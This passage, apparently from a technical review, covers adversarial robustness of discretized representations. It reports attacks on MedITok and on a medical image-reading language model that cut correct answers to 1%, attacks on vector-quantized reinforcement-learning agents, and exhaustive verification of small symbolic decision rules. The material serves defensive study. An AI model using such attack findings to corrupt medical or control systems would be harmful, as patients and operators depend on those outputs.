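For MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images, both attacks changed nearly every symbol, but only the one that kept going after crossing an edge did severe harm. The same happened with a language model that reads medical images through MedITok and answers questions about them. Random noise changed 75% of the symbols and did no harm. The attack that stopped after crossing left 98% of the answers intact, while the one that kept going left 1% correct. Finite scalar quantization is an exception, since crossing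 an edge did about as much harm as going further.

The networks probably tolerated so many changed symbols because their inputs were codebook vectors, and neighbouring vectors can be similar. A planner compares symbols exactly, so noise that changes 75% of them would make its comparisons useless. Robust decisions therefore don't guarantee comparable symbols, and a network may handle noise well because it doesn't treat its symbols as exact.

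Robustness also depends on how a system uses the symbols. Another attack used the correct diagnoses and targeted a system that turns the symbols back into an image before classifying it. That system's score fell to 0.013 or less with all four tokenizers, while classifiers that read the symbols directly still scored between 0.74 and 0.78 on the same altered images. Loughzali and colleagues tried six defences, and none fixed every failure.

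### Agents with quantized observations

Errors matter more in control tasks because a wrong action changes what the agent faces next. In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) rounded each measurement of five simulated bodies, such as a walker and a pendulum, to one of 8 or 16 learned values. They trained the agents on the rounded values, then disturbed the measurements during testing.

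The table shows robustness scores averaged over the five tasks, where higher is better. One attack looked for measurements that would change the agent's action as much as possible, and the other for measurements that would lead to an action with a low estimated value:

| Agent | Random noise | Attack on the action | Attack on the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 81.7 | 53.0 | 54.7 |
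| Evenly spaced levels | 85.7 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| Learned levels | 87.8 | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Robust training, original measurements | 93.6 | 74.0 | 64.5 |
| Robust training, learned levels | 94.0 | 80.8 | 66.0 |

Rounding helped against all three disturbances, and learned levels did better than evenly spaced ones. The result for random noise is the most reliable, because blocked gradients can't explain it. Luu and colleagues count rounding's lack of a gradient as an advantage, but the same property made thermometer encoding look stronger than it was. Some of the gain against the two attacks might disappear if an attacker worked around the rounding.

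The agents gained little from discretization with 32 levels, and with too few levels they performed worse even without noise. Rounding also helps little once the disturbance is large enough to push values across the edges between levels. In the video game Freeway, reducing each pixel to four levels preserved a score of 32.9 under an attack that reduced the ordinary agent's score to zero. In Pong, a stronger attack reduced the four-level agent's score to −20.3, close to the minimum of −21.

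Meyer and colleagues' agents adapted faster with discrete codes when walls and objects moved. This problem differs from noise or attack because the agents' observations were accurate and the environment had changed.

### Checking every case

A decision rule that uses only a few atoms is small enough to check completely. The five changing atoms in the two-block world allow 32 combinations, three of which can occur. Suppose the rule is to unstack A if A is on B, put A down if the gripper holds it, and otherwise wait. A program can run the rule on all 32 combinations and confirm that none, even an impossible one, leads to a forbidden action. If the inputs were real-valued measurements, there would be too many to check one by one.

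The same kind of check can show how many wrong atoms a decision can withstand. Any two of the three possible states differ in at least three atoms, so if one atom is wrong, the correct state is still the closest. A robot that always chooses the possible state closest to its reading makes the right decision in all 15 cases with one wrong atom. If each atom is wrong 2% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is wrong in 9.6% of readings, but two or more are wrong in only 0.4%.

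This protection comes from redundancy. The two-bit code for the same states, 00, 01 and 10, has almost none, since a single wrong bit can turn 00 into either of the other states. In Mandler's efficient schemes, every combination of answers stands for a real category, so a wrong answer always leads to another valid category and the mistake can't be detected. A compact code can therefore be less robust than one with spare atoms.

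The calculation assumes independent errors, which is optimistic when all five atoms come from the same picture. If a shadow makes A appear to be on the table, several atoms may be wrong together and still describe a possible state.

Checking also becomes harder as the number of symbols grows. The 225 bits that vary in Latplan's 8-puzzle allow about 5 × 10⁶⁷ combinations. A logic solver can sometimes prove a property without listing every case, but the proof holds only for the model the solver is given. A learned model can be wrong, as Latplan's board with two sixes showed.

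The greatest gap is between the picture and the logical atoms the encoder derives from it. A proof that the robot never tries to put down a block it isn't holding applies only if the robot is in fact holding block A whenever the encoder outputs holding(A). Of the six defences that Loughzali and colleagues tested, only one had a formal guarantee. It adds random noise just before quantization and takes a majority vote over many repetitions. Such a guarantee covers limited changes to a given input, but it can't establish that the encoder gave the right symbol for the original input.
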